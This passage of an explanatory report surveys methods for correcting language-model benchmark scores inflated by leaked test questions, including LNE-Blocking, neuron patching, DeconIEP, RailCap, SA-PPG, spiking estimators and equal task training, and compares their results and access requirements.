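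LNE-Blocking also lowers the scores of models that have not been trained on the test. On HumanEval, CodeGen-6B fell from 16.5% to 7.3% and Llama 3.1-8B from 34.8% to 29.3% before Hou and colleagues leaked any test data to them. Microsoft's small Phi-1 fell from 52.4% to 27.4%. Hou and colleagues suggest that Phi-1 may be overfitted, because its developers trained it on textbook-style material and exercises written by GPT-3.5. But LNE-Blocking could also cause such a drop by damaging a model that has a narrow range of good answers.

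The results on heavily contaminated models are better. CodeLlama-7B scored 87.0% on HumanEval after the leak and 27.1% with blocking, close to its clean score of 31.1%. On GSM8K, blocking lowered the score of Llama 3.1-8B, the model on which TED failed, from 99.3% to 48.8%. Its clean greedy score was 55.5%.

The entropy calculation contributes less than the blocking. Across different amounts of contamination, the corrected score for CodeLlama on HumanEval was off by an average of 3.7 points. When Hou and colleagues skipped the calculation and always blocked three tokens, the average error rose to 4.1 points.

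### Shortcut-neuron patching

Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, intervene inside the model. A neuron is a small unit in the network that produces a number, its activation, for each token. They suspect that a leak turns some neurons into shortcuts from a question to its memorised answer, and they look for these neurons in an experiment:

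1. They fine-tune a base model with leaked test questions and fine-tune another copy without them.
2. They give both versions the leaked questions and look for neurons whose activations differ most.
3. They take neurons in groups of 512, replace their activations with those of the original base model, and measure both versions' accuracy. The best groups lower the contaminated model's accuracy and leave the clean model's unchanged:

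Each neuron gets a causal score, equal to *drop in contaminated model's accuracy + 1 − drop in clean model's accuracy*. The researchers select the 5,000 neurons with the highest scores, about 1.4% of those in Llama 2-7B. To test another model built on the same base, they run it alongside the base model and copy the base model's activations into the selected neurons at every token.

If patching a group lowers the contaminated model's accuracy from 80% to 60% and the clean model's from 20% to 18%, the group's causal score is 0.20 + (1 − 0.02) = 1.18.

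Llama 2-7B scored 80.0% on half of GSM8K's test questions after training on them five times. Patching lowered this to 30.2%. It hardly changed the score of a version fine-tuned only on general instructions, which went from 20.2% to 21.5%. Patching also lowered the ARC-Challenge score of a model that other researchers had contaminated through continued pretraining, from 76.8% to 59.3%.

Copying activations from the base model may remove useful learning along with the memorised answers. It lowered the score of a model fine-tuned on GSM8K's separate training problems from 35.0% to 28.5%, although the model had seen no test questions. Zhu, Tu and colleagues welcome this drop because they also want to remove the advantage of knowing a benchmark's format. But if the goal is to estimate the score without a test leak, 28.5% is 6.5 points too low.

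### DeconIEP

A model converts each token of a question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Chai and colleagues make small changes to these numbers. The text of the question stays the same, but the model receives a slightly different input. They call the method DeconIEP, for decontamination via inference-time embedding perturbation:

1. The evaluator chooses a reference model, usually the base model from which the tested one was fine-tuned.
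2. The evaluator trains a small network, the generator, on about 400 questions from the same benchmark that are not in the test. The generator takes a question's embeddings and produces a change to each number. Training rewards changes that bring the tested model's output probabilities closer to the reference model's.
3. The evaluator adds the generator's changes to each test question and scores the tested model as usual.

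A formula limits the size of the changes:

*change = ζ × tanh(generator's output)*

The tanh function always gives a value between −1 and 1, so no number can change by more than *ζ*, which Chai and colleagues usually set to 0.001.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. The DeconIEP paper proves that if a model's average divergence from the clean model is *K*, the two models' accuracy can differ by at most √(*K*/2). A divergence of 0.02 would limit the error to 10 percentage points. The bound does not guarantee that DeconIEP works, because the clean model is unavailable and the generator learns from the reference model instead.

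The method did well on average in Chai and colleagues' experiments with contaminated versions of Mistral-7B. The last column gives the change in accuracy on a benchmark that had not leaked. They tested the model contaminated with MMLU on TruthfulQA, and vice versa.

| | TruthfulQA, 1 copy | TruthfulQA, 3 copies | TruthfulQA, 5 copies | MMLU, 3 copies | Change on the unleaked benchmark (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
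| Clean model | 28.7% | 28.7% | 28.7% | 45.1% | – |
| Contaminated model | 89.0% | 97.6% | 99.5% | 89.2% | – |
| With TED | 78.5% | 53.5% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 2.8 and 3.0 |
| With neuron patching | 63.0% | 66.8% | 62.1% | 38.0% | 12.9 and 15.2 |
| With DeconIEP | 36.6% | 53.3% | 59.5% | 45.8% | 1.9 and 1.6 |

On MMLU, DeconIEP brought the score within a point of the clean score. On TruthfulQA, with three copies of the test in the training data, it removed 64% of the inflation, about the same as TED, but the score was still almost 25 points too high. TED's scores were far too high with one copy and far too low with five. Rewriting the questions with Inference-Time Decontamination left the score at 97.6% with three copies.

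A larger *ζ* removes more of the inflation but also does more damage to the model's accuracy. For Llama 3 on MMLU, raising *ζ* from 0.001 to 0.003 reduced the error from 16.5 to 3.4 points, while the loss of accuracy on unleaked questions from another benchmark rose from 4.1 to 7.0 points. An evaluator who does not know the clean score cannot tell which setting comes closest to it.

The small loss of accuracy on another benchmark may also make DeconIEP look better than it is. In *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination*, Sun, Zhan and Gales (2026) leaked half of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to Llama-3.2-3B. DeconIEP lowered accuracy on the leaked half from 60.6% to 42.7%, only 0.7 points below the clean model, but it also lowered accuracy on the unleaked half from 42.2% to 32.0%. Someone who did not know which half had leaked would apply the method to both and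 get an overall score of about 37%, compared with about 43% for the clean model. Unlike in the original set-up, they trained the generator on the whole benchmark rather than on separate questions.

### RailCap

*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* proposes a method that intervenes only when a response starts to follow the memorised one. RailCap treats the greedy response as a rail and tries to push samples off it:

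1. The model answers once with greedy decoding. A program stores every run of four tokens in this response, together with the token that came next.
2. The model answers again by sampling. After each token, the program checks whether the last four tokens match a stored run.
3. If they do, the program finds the token that came next in the greedy response. If that token is now the most probable one, the program reduces its probability to that of the runner-up and rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 100%.
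4. The model draws its next token, and the check repeats until the response ends.

Suppose the greedy token has a probability of 97%, the runner-up 2% and a third token 1%. At a temperature of 1, the cap changes these to 40%, 40% and 20%, so the sample has a 60% chance of leaving the greedy response. If it returns to the greedy response for four tokens, the program applies the cap again.

The researchers chose this cap because, when the clean and contaminated models ranked different next tokens first, the clean model's top token was the contaminated model's second-ranked token about half the time. Banning the greedy token completely gave worse results.

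The cap can also harm correct reasoning. After "12 + 5 =", only 17 is right, but if the previous four tokens match the greedy response, the model has at most a 50% chance of writing it, even if it can add.

### Access and computation

The five methods differ in what the evaluator must have:

| Method | Access to the tested model | Computation | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED | Text of its responses | 51 responses per question | None |
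| LNE-Blocking | All next-token probabilities and control over token choice | Two responses per question | None, but *T* must suit the task |
| Neuron patching | Weights and activations | 78 hours on three A100 chips to find the neurons for each architecture, then two models running together | Base model |
| DeconIEP | Weights, embeddings and gradients (used in training) | Training a generator, then one response per question | Base model or earlier version |
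| RailCap | All next-token probabilities and control over token choice | One greedy response and a set of samples (50 in the experiments) per question | None |

LNE-Blocking needs no reference model during the test, but Hou and colleagues chose *T* by comparing Llama 2 before and after a known leak, then used the same value for other models. An evaluator with a new type of task would have to repeat that experiment. DeconIEP can use a reference model that has seen some of the benchmark. Chai and colleagues' results were largely stable when up to 30% of the benchmark had leaked to that model.

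### Errors that cancel out

Researchers have usually judged these methods by the average gap, the difference between the contaminated model's corrected score and the clean model's score:

*average gap = |average corrected score − average clean score|*

In August 2026, *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* challenged this measure because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the corrected model's probability of solving a question is 0.2 above the clean model's on half the questions and 0.2 below it on the other half, the average gap is zero, even though the correction has not restored the clean model's performance on any question.

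The paper's alternative is SA-PPG, the Stratified Aggregate of Per-question Probability Gaps. Researchers calculate it in four steps:

1. They sample 50 responses to each question from the clean model and from the corrected model. The share of correct responses estimates each model's solve probability.
2. For each question, they take the absolute difference between the two probabilities, so that positive and negative errors cannot cancel.
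3. They group the questions by the clean model's solve probability, with one group for 0–2%, another for 2–4%, and so on.
4. They average the differences within each group, and then average the results of all groups that contain at least one question.

*SA-PPG = average over groups of (average |corrected solve probability − clean solve probability| within the group)*

For errors of 0.2 in both directions, SA-PPG is 0.2 instead of zero.

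The grouping matters when the clean model is weak. Suppose the clean model always fails 90 of 100 questions and solves each of the other 10 with a probability of 0.8. A correction that makes the contaminated model fail every question would match the clean model exactly on those 90, so the plain average of the differences would be only 0.08. With grouping, the 90 questions form one group and the other 10 form another, so SA-PPG is (0 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.40.

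### The reversal on Llama 2

The researchers compared the methods on Llama 2-7B after leaking 660 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions to it. In the table, "too high" is the part of the error from questions whose solve probability remained above the clean value, and "too low" is the part from questions that ended below it. The two parts add up to the plain average error per question.

| Method | Average gap | Too high | Too low | Per-question average | SA-PPG |
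|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.3192 | 0.3518 | 0.0275 | 0.3793 | 0.3261 |
| TED | 0.2813 | 0.3198 | 0.0338 | 0.3536 | 0.3250 |
| Neuron patching | 0.1812 | 0.2088 | 0.0311 | 0.2399 | 0.2476 |
| LNE-Blocking | 0.0235 | 0.1043 | 0.0836 | 0.1879 | 0.2932 |
| RailCap | 0.0728 | 0.1214 | 0.0420 | 0.1634 | 0.1914 |
| Failing every question | – | 0 | 0.2190 | 0.2190 | 0.4903 |

LNE-Blocking has the best average gap, which is almost perfect, but its SA-PPG is only slightly better than with no correction. RailCap has the best SA-PPG. LNE-Blocking's average gap is small largely because its errors in the two directions are nearly the same size and cancel out.

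This reversal appears only after the per-question differences are grouped. On their plain average, LNE-Blocking still halves the error and comes second to RailCap. Grouping puts it behind neuron patching by giving more weight to the relatively few questions that the clean model often solves. That weighting is a choice that prevents a method from looking good by failing everything, but it also means that SA-PPG does not describe the typical question on the benchmark.

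The comparison may also be ill-suited to LNE-Blocking, because Hou and colleagues designed the method for a single greedy response, while SA-PPG measures how often sampled responses are correct.

RailCap and SA-PPG come from the same four researchers, three of whom also worked on LNE-Blocking. They had no obvious reason to make LNE-Blocking look bad, but they introduced SA-PPG together with RailCap, which had the lowest, and therefore best, SA-PPG in all six of their tests. The tests covered Llama 2, Gemma 4 and Pythia, with leaks of either the original questions or paraphrases. When paraphrases had leaked, LNE-Blocking was worse than no correction on all three models.

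RailCap is still far from restoring the clean model. On Llama 2, it removed 41% of the untreated SA-PPG when the original questions had leaked and 18% when paraphrases had leaked. Even a perfect correction would not score exactly zero, because sampling is random. Solve probabilities estimated from two batches of 50 responses by the same clean model differed by an average of 0.041 per question. With one response per batch, the average difference was 0.190, which is why the researchers use many responses.

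Sun, Zhan and Gales had found the same problem independently in June 2026. They compared the probability that each model assigned to the correct option on multiple-choice questions. For Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU-Pro, rewording the questions and shuffling the options cut the average gap from 17.2 to 8.4 points, but the per-question difference fell only from 0.2311 to 0.2296. DeconIEP reduced the average gap to 0.7 points and the per-question difference to 0.2187.

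Their own method uses several versions of the contaminated model, trained on the same data in different orders. They found that the probability of a memorised answer varies more between versions than the probability of an answer the model would have known anyway. They therefore multiply the probability of the correct option by 1 − 2*σ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of that probability across versions. For example, with a *σ* of 0.2, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.54. This correction reduced the per-question difference to 0.1482 and brought accuracy on the leaked half to 43.7%, close to the clean 43.4%. But accuracy on the unleaked half fell from 42.2% to 30.0%. The method can only lower the probability of a correct answer, and it requires the developer to train and release several versions of the model.

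### Is an accurate average enough for ranking?

The ranking of models will be correct if a correction gets every model's average score right, or wrong by the same amount, however the errors are distributed across questions. An evaluator who only wants a ranking therefore does not need to know how likely each model is to solve a particular question.

Errors that cancel for one model may not cancel for another. On GSM8K, LNE-Blocking left heavily contaminated Llama 2 about 8 points above its clean score and put uncontaminated Llama 3.1 below its own by 8 points. Their clean scores are 41 points apart, so their order did not change. On HumanEval, with no deliberate leak to either model, CodeGen-6B scored 16.5% and Llama 2-7B scored 12.8%. After LNE-Blocking, Llama 2 led by 9.8% to 7.3%. CodeGen's original lead was only six problems, but a ranking matters most when models score close together.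 TED reversed a much larger gap on GSM8K, where heavily contaminated Llama 3.1 scored 5.0% and Llama 2 scored 11.3%, although their clean scores were 71.9% and 22.1%.

A low per-question error would protect against this. The average gap cannot exceed the unweighted average of the per-question errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If a method's average per-question error were 0.02 for every model, each corrected score would be within 2 points of the clean score. RailCap's value of 0.1634 on Llama 2 guarantees only that the score is within about 16 points. SA-PPG gives no such limit for the whole benchmark, because it weights the questions differently.

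Zhu, Tu and colleagues tested the ranking directly by applying neuron patching to 19 public models built on Llama 2 and Mistral, then comparing their GSM8K scores with their scores on the maths part of MixEval, a newer benchmark. They report a rank correlation above 0.95 after patching, but the unpatched scores in the same table already have a correlation of about 0.92 with MixEval. Almost all of the improvement comes from one model, llamaRAGdrama, which fell from 45.2% to 21.7% on GSM8K after patching and scored only 15.5% on MixEval. Without it, the correlation is 0.96 both before and after patching, so for this group patching was useful mainly for catching one badly inflated score.

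Many other uses of a benchmark also need more than an average. A developer may want to know which topics a model is weak in, and a correction that is right overall can lower the algebra score too much and the geometry score too little. The June and August measures would show such errors if researchers applied them to each topic separately.

### Closed models and reasoning models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers contaminated themselves, because they needed a clean version of each model to check the result. The models are small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the leaks came from fine-tuning or brief continued training on a concentrated set of test questions. A real leak may consist of a few copies spread over trillions of tokens of pretraining data, and the model may store it differently. Hou and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both say reproducing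 such leaks from scratch would cost too much.

A leak during pretraining is a particular problem for neuron patching and DeconIEP, which use the base model as a stand-in for a clean one. If a developer fine-tuned ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base and an evaluator used that base model as the reference, both models would have trained on most of GSM8K, and the correction would be unlikely to remove the memorised answers. DeconIEP tolerates a reference model that has seen 30% of a benchmark, but not one that has seen 80%.

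TED is the only one of the five methods that needs only a closed model's text output, but it performed worst on heavily contaminated models. The others require the model's weights, or at least the ability to change token probabilities at every step, which a developer's interface usually does not allow. Evaluators could ask the developer to run the correction, but they would then have to trust the developer's result.

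Reasoning models pose a different problem because reinforcement learning can hide the difference between leaked and unleaked questions. Wang and colleagues found that it also lowers the entropy of a model's responses. LNE-Blocking would then block about as many tokens on unleaked questions as on leaked ones. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model research and theory, similarly notes that training on human feedback can erase the probability signals that detectors use.

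A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its final answer, so blocking the first seven may only change how the response begins. Two samples can also reach the same remembered answer through very different text, in which case TED would keep both and RailCap would rarely intervene. None of the experiments tested these methods on a reasoning model, so there is little basis for using the corrected scores to compare the leading models of late 2026.

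## Corrections that need access to training

Every correction described so far starts after training has finished. A developer controls the training data, so it can also prepare for leaks in advance. In May 2026, Wei and colleagues proposed "spiking", in which developers deliberately add a few test questions to the training data so that they can later estimate the effect of unintended leaks.

### How spiking works

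Membership inference gives each question a score, but not the probability that the question leaked. To convert one into the other, a developer has to know how leaked and unleaked questions tend to score on its particular model. Researchers who lack such examples have used stand-ins, such as paraphrases in place of unleaked questions, or reference models in place of a clean one. These may differ from the real thing in ways that have nothing to do with the leak. With spiking, chance alone decides which questions leak:

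1. Before training, the developer picks some test questions at random. It inserts some of them into the training data a known number of times and keeps the others out.
2. After training, it calculates a membership-inference score for each of these questions.
3. It fits a curve that turns the score into a probability. Wei and colleagues use Platt scaling, which has only two numbers to fit, *a* and *b*:

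   *probability of a leak = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × score + b))*

4. It applies the curve to the rest of the benchmark and uses the probabilities to correct the model's score.

If *a* is 4 and *b* is −2, a question with a score of 0.5 has a 50% probability of having leaked, and one with a score of 1 has an 88% probability.

This curve is the memorisation predictor. Some corrections also need a correctness predictor, which estimates how likely the model would be to answer a question correctly without the leak. Wei and colleagues mostly use a second language model for this, taking its confidence in the right answer as a sign of how easy the question is. They then fit a curve to the clean model's results on unleaked questions.

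### Four estimators of the clean score

For each question, let *y* be 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not. Let *m* be the estimated probability that the question leaked, and *c* the estimated probability that a clean model would get it right. With *n* questions, the four estimators are:

| Estimator | Formula | Treatment of leaked questions |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | sum of *y* ÷ *n* | Counts them like any others |
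| Inverse propensity weighting (IPW) | sum of (1 − *m*) × *y* ÷ sum of (1 − *m*) | Gives them less weight |
| Imputation | sum of *c* ÷ *n* | Replaces every result, leaked or not, with a prediction |
| Combined | sum of [*m* × *c* + (1 − *m*) × *y*] ÷ *n* | Replaces results in proportion to the probability of a leak |

Suppose 150 of a benchmark's 500 questions have leaked, and they are harder than the rest. A clean model would get 175 of the other 350 right and 45 of the 150, for a score of 220 out of 500, or 44%. A model trained on the leaked questions gets the same 175, plus 141 of the 150, so the naive estimate is 316 out of 500, or 63.2%.

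If the developer knows exactly which questions leaked, IPW removes them and gives 175 out of 350, or 50%. This is still 6 points above the true 44%, because the remaining questions are easier than the test as a whole. Counting every leaked question as wrong would give 35%. If the correctness predictor estimates the clean model's accuracy on the leaked questions at 33%, slightly above the true 30%, the combined estimate is (175 + 49.5) ÷ 500, or 44.9%.

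Now suppose the memorisation predictor is less certain, and gives each leaked question an 80% probability of having leaked and each of the others 10%. IPW then gives 53.8%. The combined estimate is 48.6%, provided the correctness predictor is accurate on the unleaked questions. Imputation stays at 44.9%, since it doesn't use the memorisation predictor.

Imputation, by contrast, is vulnerable to errors in the correctness predictor. If the predictor were 5 points lower on every question, the imputation estimate would also fall by 5 points, to 39.9%. With perfect knowledge of the leak, the combined estimate would fall by only 1.5 points, to 43.4%, because it uses predictions for only 30% of the questions.

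### Testing the estimators on the Hubble models

Wei and colleagues tested the estimators on two Hubble models, each with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. One was clean, and the other had trained on known numbers of copies of test questions. They set aside half of the questions, about 4,000 per benchmark, as the spiked set. For each setting, they drew 1,000 tests of 500 questions from the other half, with 30% of the questions in each test leaked, and compared each estimate with the clean model's score on the same questions.

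Wei and colleagues used the contaminated model's results only for the leaked questions. For the unleaked ones, they used the clean model's results so that chance differences between the two training runs would not affect the comparison. This also removes any effect of the leak on the unleaked questions, so the errors below are probably smaller than a developer would see in practice.

The memorisation predictors were almost perfect on heavily repeated questions but barely better than chance on questions seen once. The simplest predictor, the average loss over a question's tokens, had an AUC on MMLU of 1.000 for questions with 64 or 256 copies in the training data, 0.720 for 16 copies and 0.532 for one. Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K%, reached 0.563 for one copy. Even a direct comparison with the clean model's probabilities, which no developer would have in practice, reached only 0.529, so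 better detectors may not help much.

The table below shows typical errors on MMLU in points, measured as root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses. IPW and the combined estimator used Min-K%++, and the correctness predictor used Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. In the last three columns, every leaked question had at least 64 copies, and Wei and colleagues chose these questions by how confident the clean model was in the right answer.

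| Estimator | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies | Easy questions leaked | Medium questions leaked | Hard questions leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 29.2 |
| IPW | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 22.3 |
| Imputation | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 15.4 |

When questions leaked at random and in many copies, the combined estimator cut the error from 13.1 points to 1.8. With a single copy, it did slightly worse than no correction, but this matters little because a single copy hardly inflates the score.

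The results in the last three columns are less encouraging. If the leaked questions are easy, the clean model would have got nearly all of them right anyway, so the observed score is almost correct and the combined estimator increases the error from half a point to 11 points. If the questions are hard, the estimator removes only about half of the error. The correctness predictor is the weak part. Its average bias was under 1 point over the whole of MMLU, but 16 points on the easy questions and 15 on the hard ones, presumably because its predictions for both were closer to the average.

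These are extreme cases. An error of 29.2 points from 30% of the questions means that accuracy on the leaked ones rose by about 97 points, so the clean model must have failed nearly all of them. Real leaks probably fall in between. But a developer who doesn't know whether easy or hard questions leaked can't tell from the corrected score whether the correction helped.

Wei and colleagues also tried a rule that needs no spiking. It drops every question whose membership-inference score exceeds a threshold, which they chose much as Meta chose its own for Llama 3. The rule usually flagged about 60% of the questions when only 30% had leaked. When questions leaked at random, it was less accurate on HellaSwag and PIQA than no correction, at every number of copies tested.

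The estimators' performance also varied between benchmarks. These are the errors when questions leaked at random with 64 or 256 copies:

| Benchmark | Naive | IPW | Imputation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, fill in the blank | 4.6 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| WinoGrande, multiple choice | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 5.8 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| MMLU | 13.1 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| PIQA | 5.3 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
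| PopQA (short factual questions) | 24.0 | 18.2 | 1.4 | 9.1 |

On PopQA, good detection did not ensure an accurate correction. Min-K%++ separated the heavily leaked questions from the unleaked ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.995, but IPW still left an error of 18.2 points. An error that large implies that the leaked questions kept about two-thirds as much weight as the others. The predictor ranked the questions correctly but gave the leaked ones far too low a probability of being leaked. One likely reason is that a single curve had to fit both questions with 256 copies and questions with one copy, and the latter look much like unleaked ones.

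### How many questions a developer must spike

Because Platt scaling fits only two parameters, about 10 spiked questions were enough to calibrate the memorisation predictor, as long as they covered the different numbers of copies. The correctness predictor needed several hundred questions the model had not seen.

A developer with several hundred unseen questions could also test the model on them directly. If the model gets about half of them right, 400 questions give a standard error of 2.5 points, not much worse than the combined estimator's typical error on MMLU. Ten questions would give a standard error of 16 points. Spiking is therefore most useful with IPW, which can correct a whole benchmark using only a handful of questions.

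The developer has to choose the spiked questions before training, but may want to correct scores on benchmarks written later. Wei and colleagues therefore calibrated the memorisation predictor on one dataset and used it on another. With ordinary Min-K% and a heavy leak, this worked about as well as calibrating on the benchmark being corrected. When they calibrated the predictor on Wikipedia passages, IPW's error was 5.5 points on MMLU and 5.8 on PopQA, compared with 13.1 and 24.0 for the naive estimator.

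The same Wikipedia calibration did harm when the leak was light, raising the error on HellaSwag from 0.9 to 5.7 points with one leaked copy. With Min-K%++, which had been the better detector on MMLU, calibrating on Wikipedia left every error the same as with no correction. A developer would have to check the chosen detector on at least one real benchmark before relying on a general spiked set.

### Giving every model the same task training

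Models can also differ in how well their training has prepared them for a type of test, even if no questions leaked. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call such preparation "training on the test task". Developers do it when they add question-and-answer data to pretraining, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo et al. consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the test questions.

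"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" proposes training every model on the same task data before comparing them. It likens this to the response to altitude training after the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training afterwards, and athletes in general took it up.

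Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models and estimated how much better the newer ones were for the same amount of computing power:

*accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r*

Here *C* is the computing power used in pretraining, *c* is the point where models begin to do better than guessing, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the advantage of the newer models, which was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

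They then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The advantage fell to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. Scores still rose with computing power, so the models had not all reached a ceiling.

As a check, they created an advantage themselves by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the task data. The copies scored 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. When both groups then received the full task training, the difference shrank to 0.6 points.

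Leaked questions could also have given the newer models their advantage. To test this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reformatted ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, two benchmarks on which newer models had no significant lead. Evaluators usually score these by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to each answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. When the questions came with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Removing the list of options from MMLU reduced their lead there from 7 points to less than 1. The newer models' advantage seems to have come from being better at multiple-choice tests rather than from having seen these questions. But this is an average over many models, and any one of them may still have trained on leaked questions.

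Giving models the same task training does not correct for leaked questions. Suppose two models get 60% of unleaked questions right after this training, but a fifth of the test has leaked to one of them, and it recites 95% of those answers correctly. That model will score 67% and appear 7 points better than the other. Fine-tuning may erase some memorised answers, as it did in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments with MATH, but not reliably. The score after training also does not estimate the released model's clean score, because training has changed the model.

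### Later results and Hardt's current view

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, the same group (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) has since extended the test to 61 models and 24 benchmarks and measured how consistently the benchmarks ranked the models. They used Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after equal training. Without ties, this means two benchmarks ordered 88% of model pairs the same way on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

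Agreement between rankings does not prove that they are right, because fine-tuning could also wipe out real differences between models. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt found some evidence against this possibility by measuring how well the models predicted new text from 2025, much as *Uncheatable Eval* does. For base models, the ranking on new text before fine-tuning largely agreed with the benchmark rankings afterwards (τ = 0.78), so the agreement seems to reflect something already present in the models before fine-tuning. For instruction-tuned models, τ was only 0.51.

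*One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (Zhang, 2026) explains that rankings by ordinary scores show users which model works best as it is, while rankings by scores after equal training show developers which model is best to adapt further.

The results can depend heavily on the choice of training data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500 differed by more than 16 points depending on which dataset they used. Their alternative, TTRA (test-time reinforcement learning alignment), needs only one example with a known answer:

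1. The model practises on that one example with reinforcement learning, mainly to learn the expected format.
2. It then answers the test questions themselves, 32 times each. The most common answer to a question counts as correct, and the training rewards responses that agree with it. The official answers play no part.
3. The evaluator scores the trained model as usual.

In one comparison using a very small model on GSM8K, TTRA took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test, while conventional fine-tuning took 32 times as long. On maths tests, several fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had published scores that averaged 27 points above the base model's. After TTRA, the gap almost disappeared, although a version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead.

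Training on the test questions is awkward for a benchmark that may have leaked, because a model that has memorised an answer will probably give it most often, and the method will then reward the model for repeating it. Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by training on half of MATH-500 and testing on the other half, and the scores were nearly the same. This shows that the procedure did not teach the models particular answers, but not whether they already knew them, since both halves may have leaked before the experiment. Majority voting also doesn't suit programming tasks, because two correct programs can look completely different.

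Moritz Hardt, who leads this line of work, still thinks benchmarks are worth saving. *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, October 2026), an interview about his new book on the subject, describes his view that they are "fundamentally broken" but can be fixed. He gave his reasons in an earlier essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. He argues that evaluators should adjust for differences in preparation because they cannot know or control what a model has trained on. He also argues that a benchmark's lasting product is its ranking of models, because rankings have often carried over from one dataset to another while scores have not. Someone who only wants a ranking therefore has less need for a clean score.

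### Access, reporting and spent questions

Only the developer can spike the training data, and only before training, so this correction can't be used for ERNIE or any other finished model. The developer must also keep the comparison questions, including copies on the web, out of the training data. If some get in, the curve will count leaked questions as unleaked.

It is also unclear how well spiking would work on a current model. The Hubble models are base models trained on exact copies, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that real leaks also include paraphrases. Reinforcement learning can remove the signals that a memorisation predictor uses. A developer might avoid this by calculating the leak probabilities on the base model and using them to correct the finished model's score, but the simulation did not test that.

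Evaluators can do equal task training without the developer's help if the weights are public. For closed models, they need a service that allows fine-tuning, which some companies do not readily offer. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt think the company is at fault in such cases. Their study left out models with more than 14 billion parameters because of the cost, but still produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, each the best of three attempts at different learning rates.

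Outsiders also have to trust what a developer reports about its training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that most models had no public figures on how much of a test was in the training data, and that outsiders could not measure this themselves. Spiking gives a developer more choices it could abuse. In the example with 500 questions, it could report anything from 44.9% to 63.2% depending on the estimator it chose, so it should commit to one before seeing the results. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers release the spiked questions so that auditors can run their own analyses. They think some would be willing, since the developers of Apertus, an open model, inserted test passages to study memorisation.

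Both approaches also use up questions. A spiked question can no longer test the model that trained on it, but ten would cost only $2,680 at GPQA's price of $268 a question. Conventional task training needs far more questions. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt considered only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples. They note that many benchmarks no longer include training examples and recommend that future ones do. At GPQA's price, 1,000 extra questions would cost $268,000, more than twice as much as GPQA itself.
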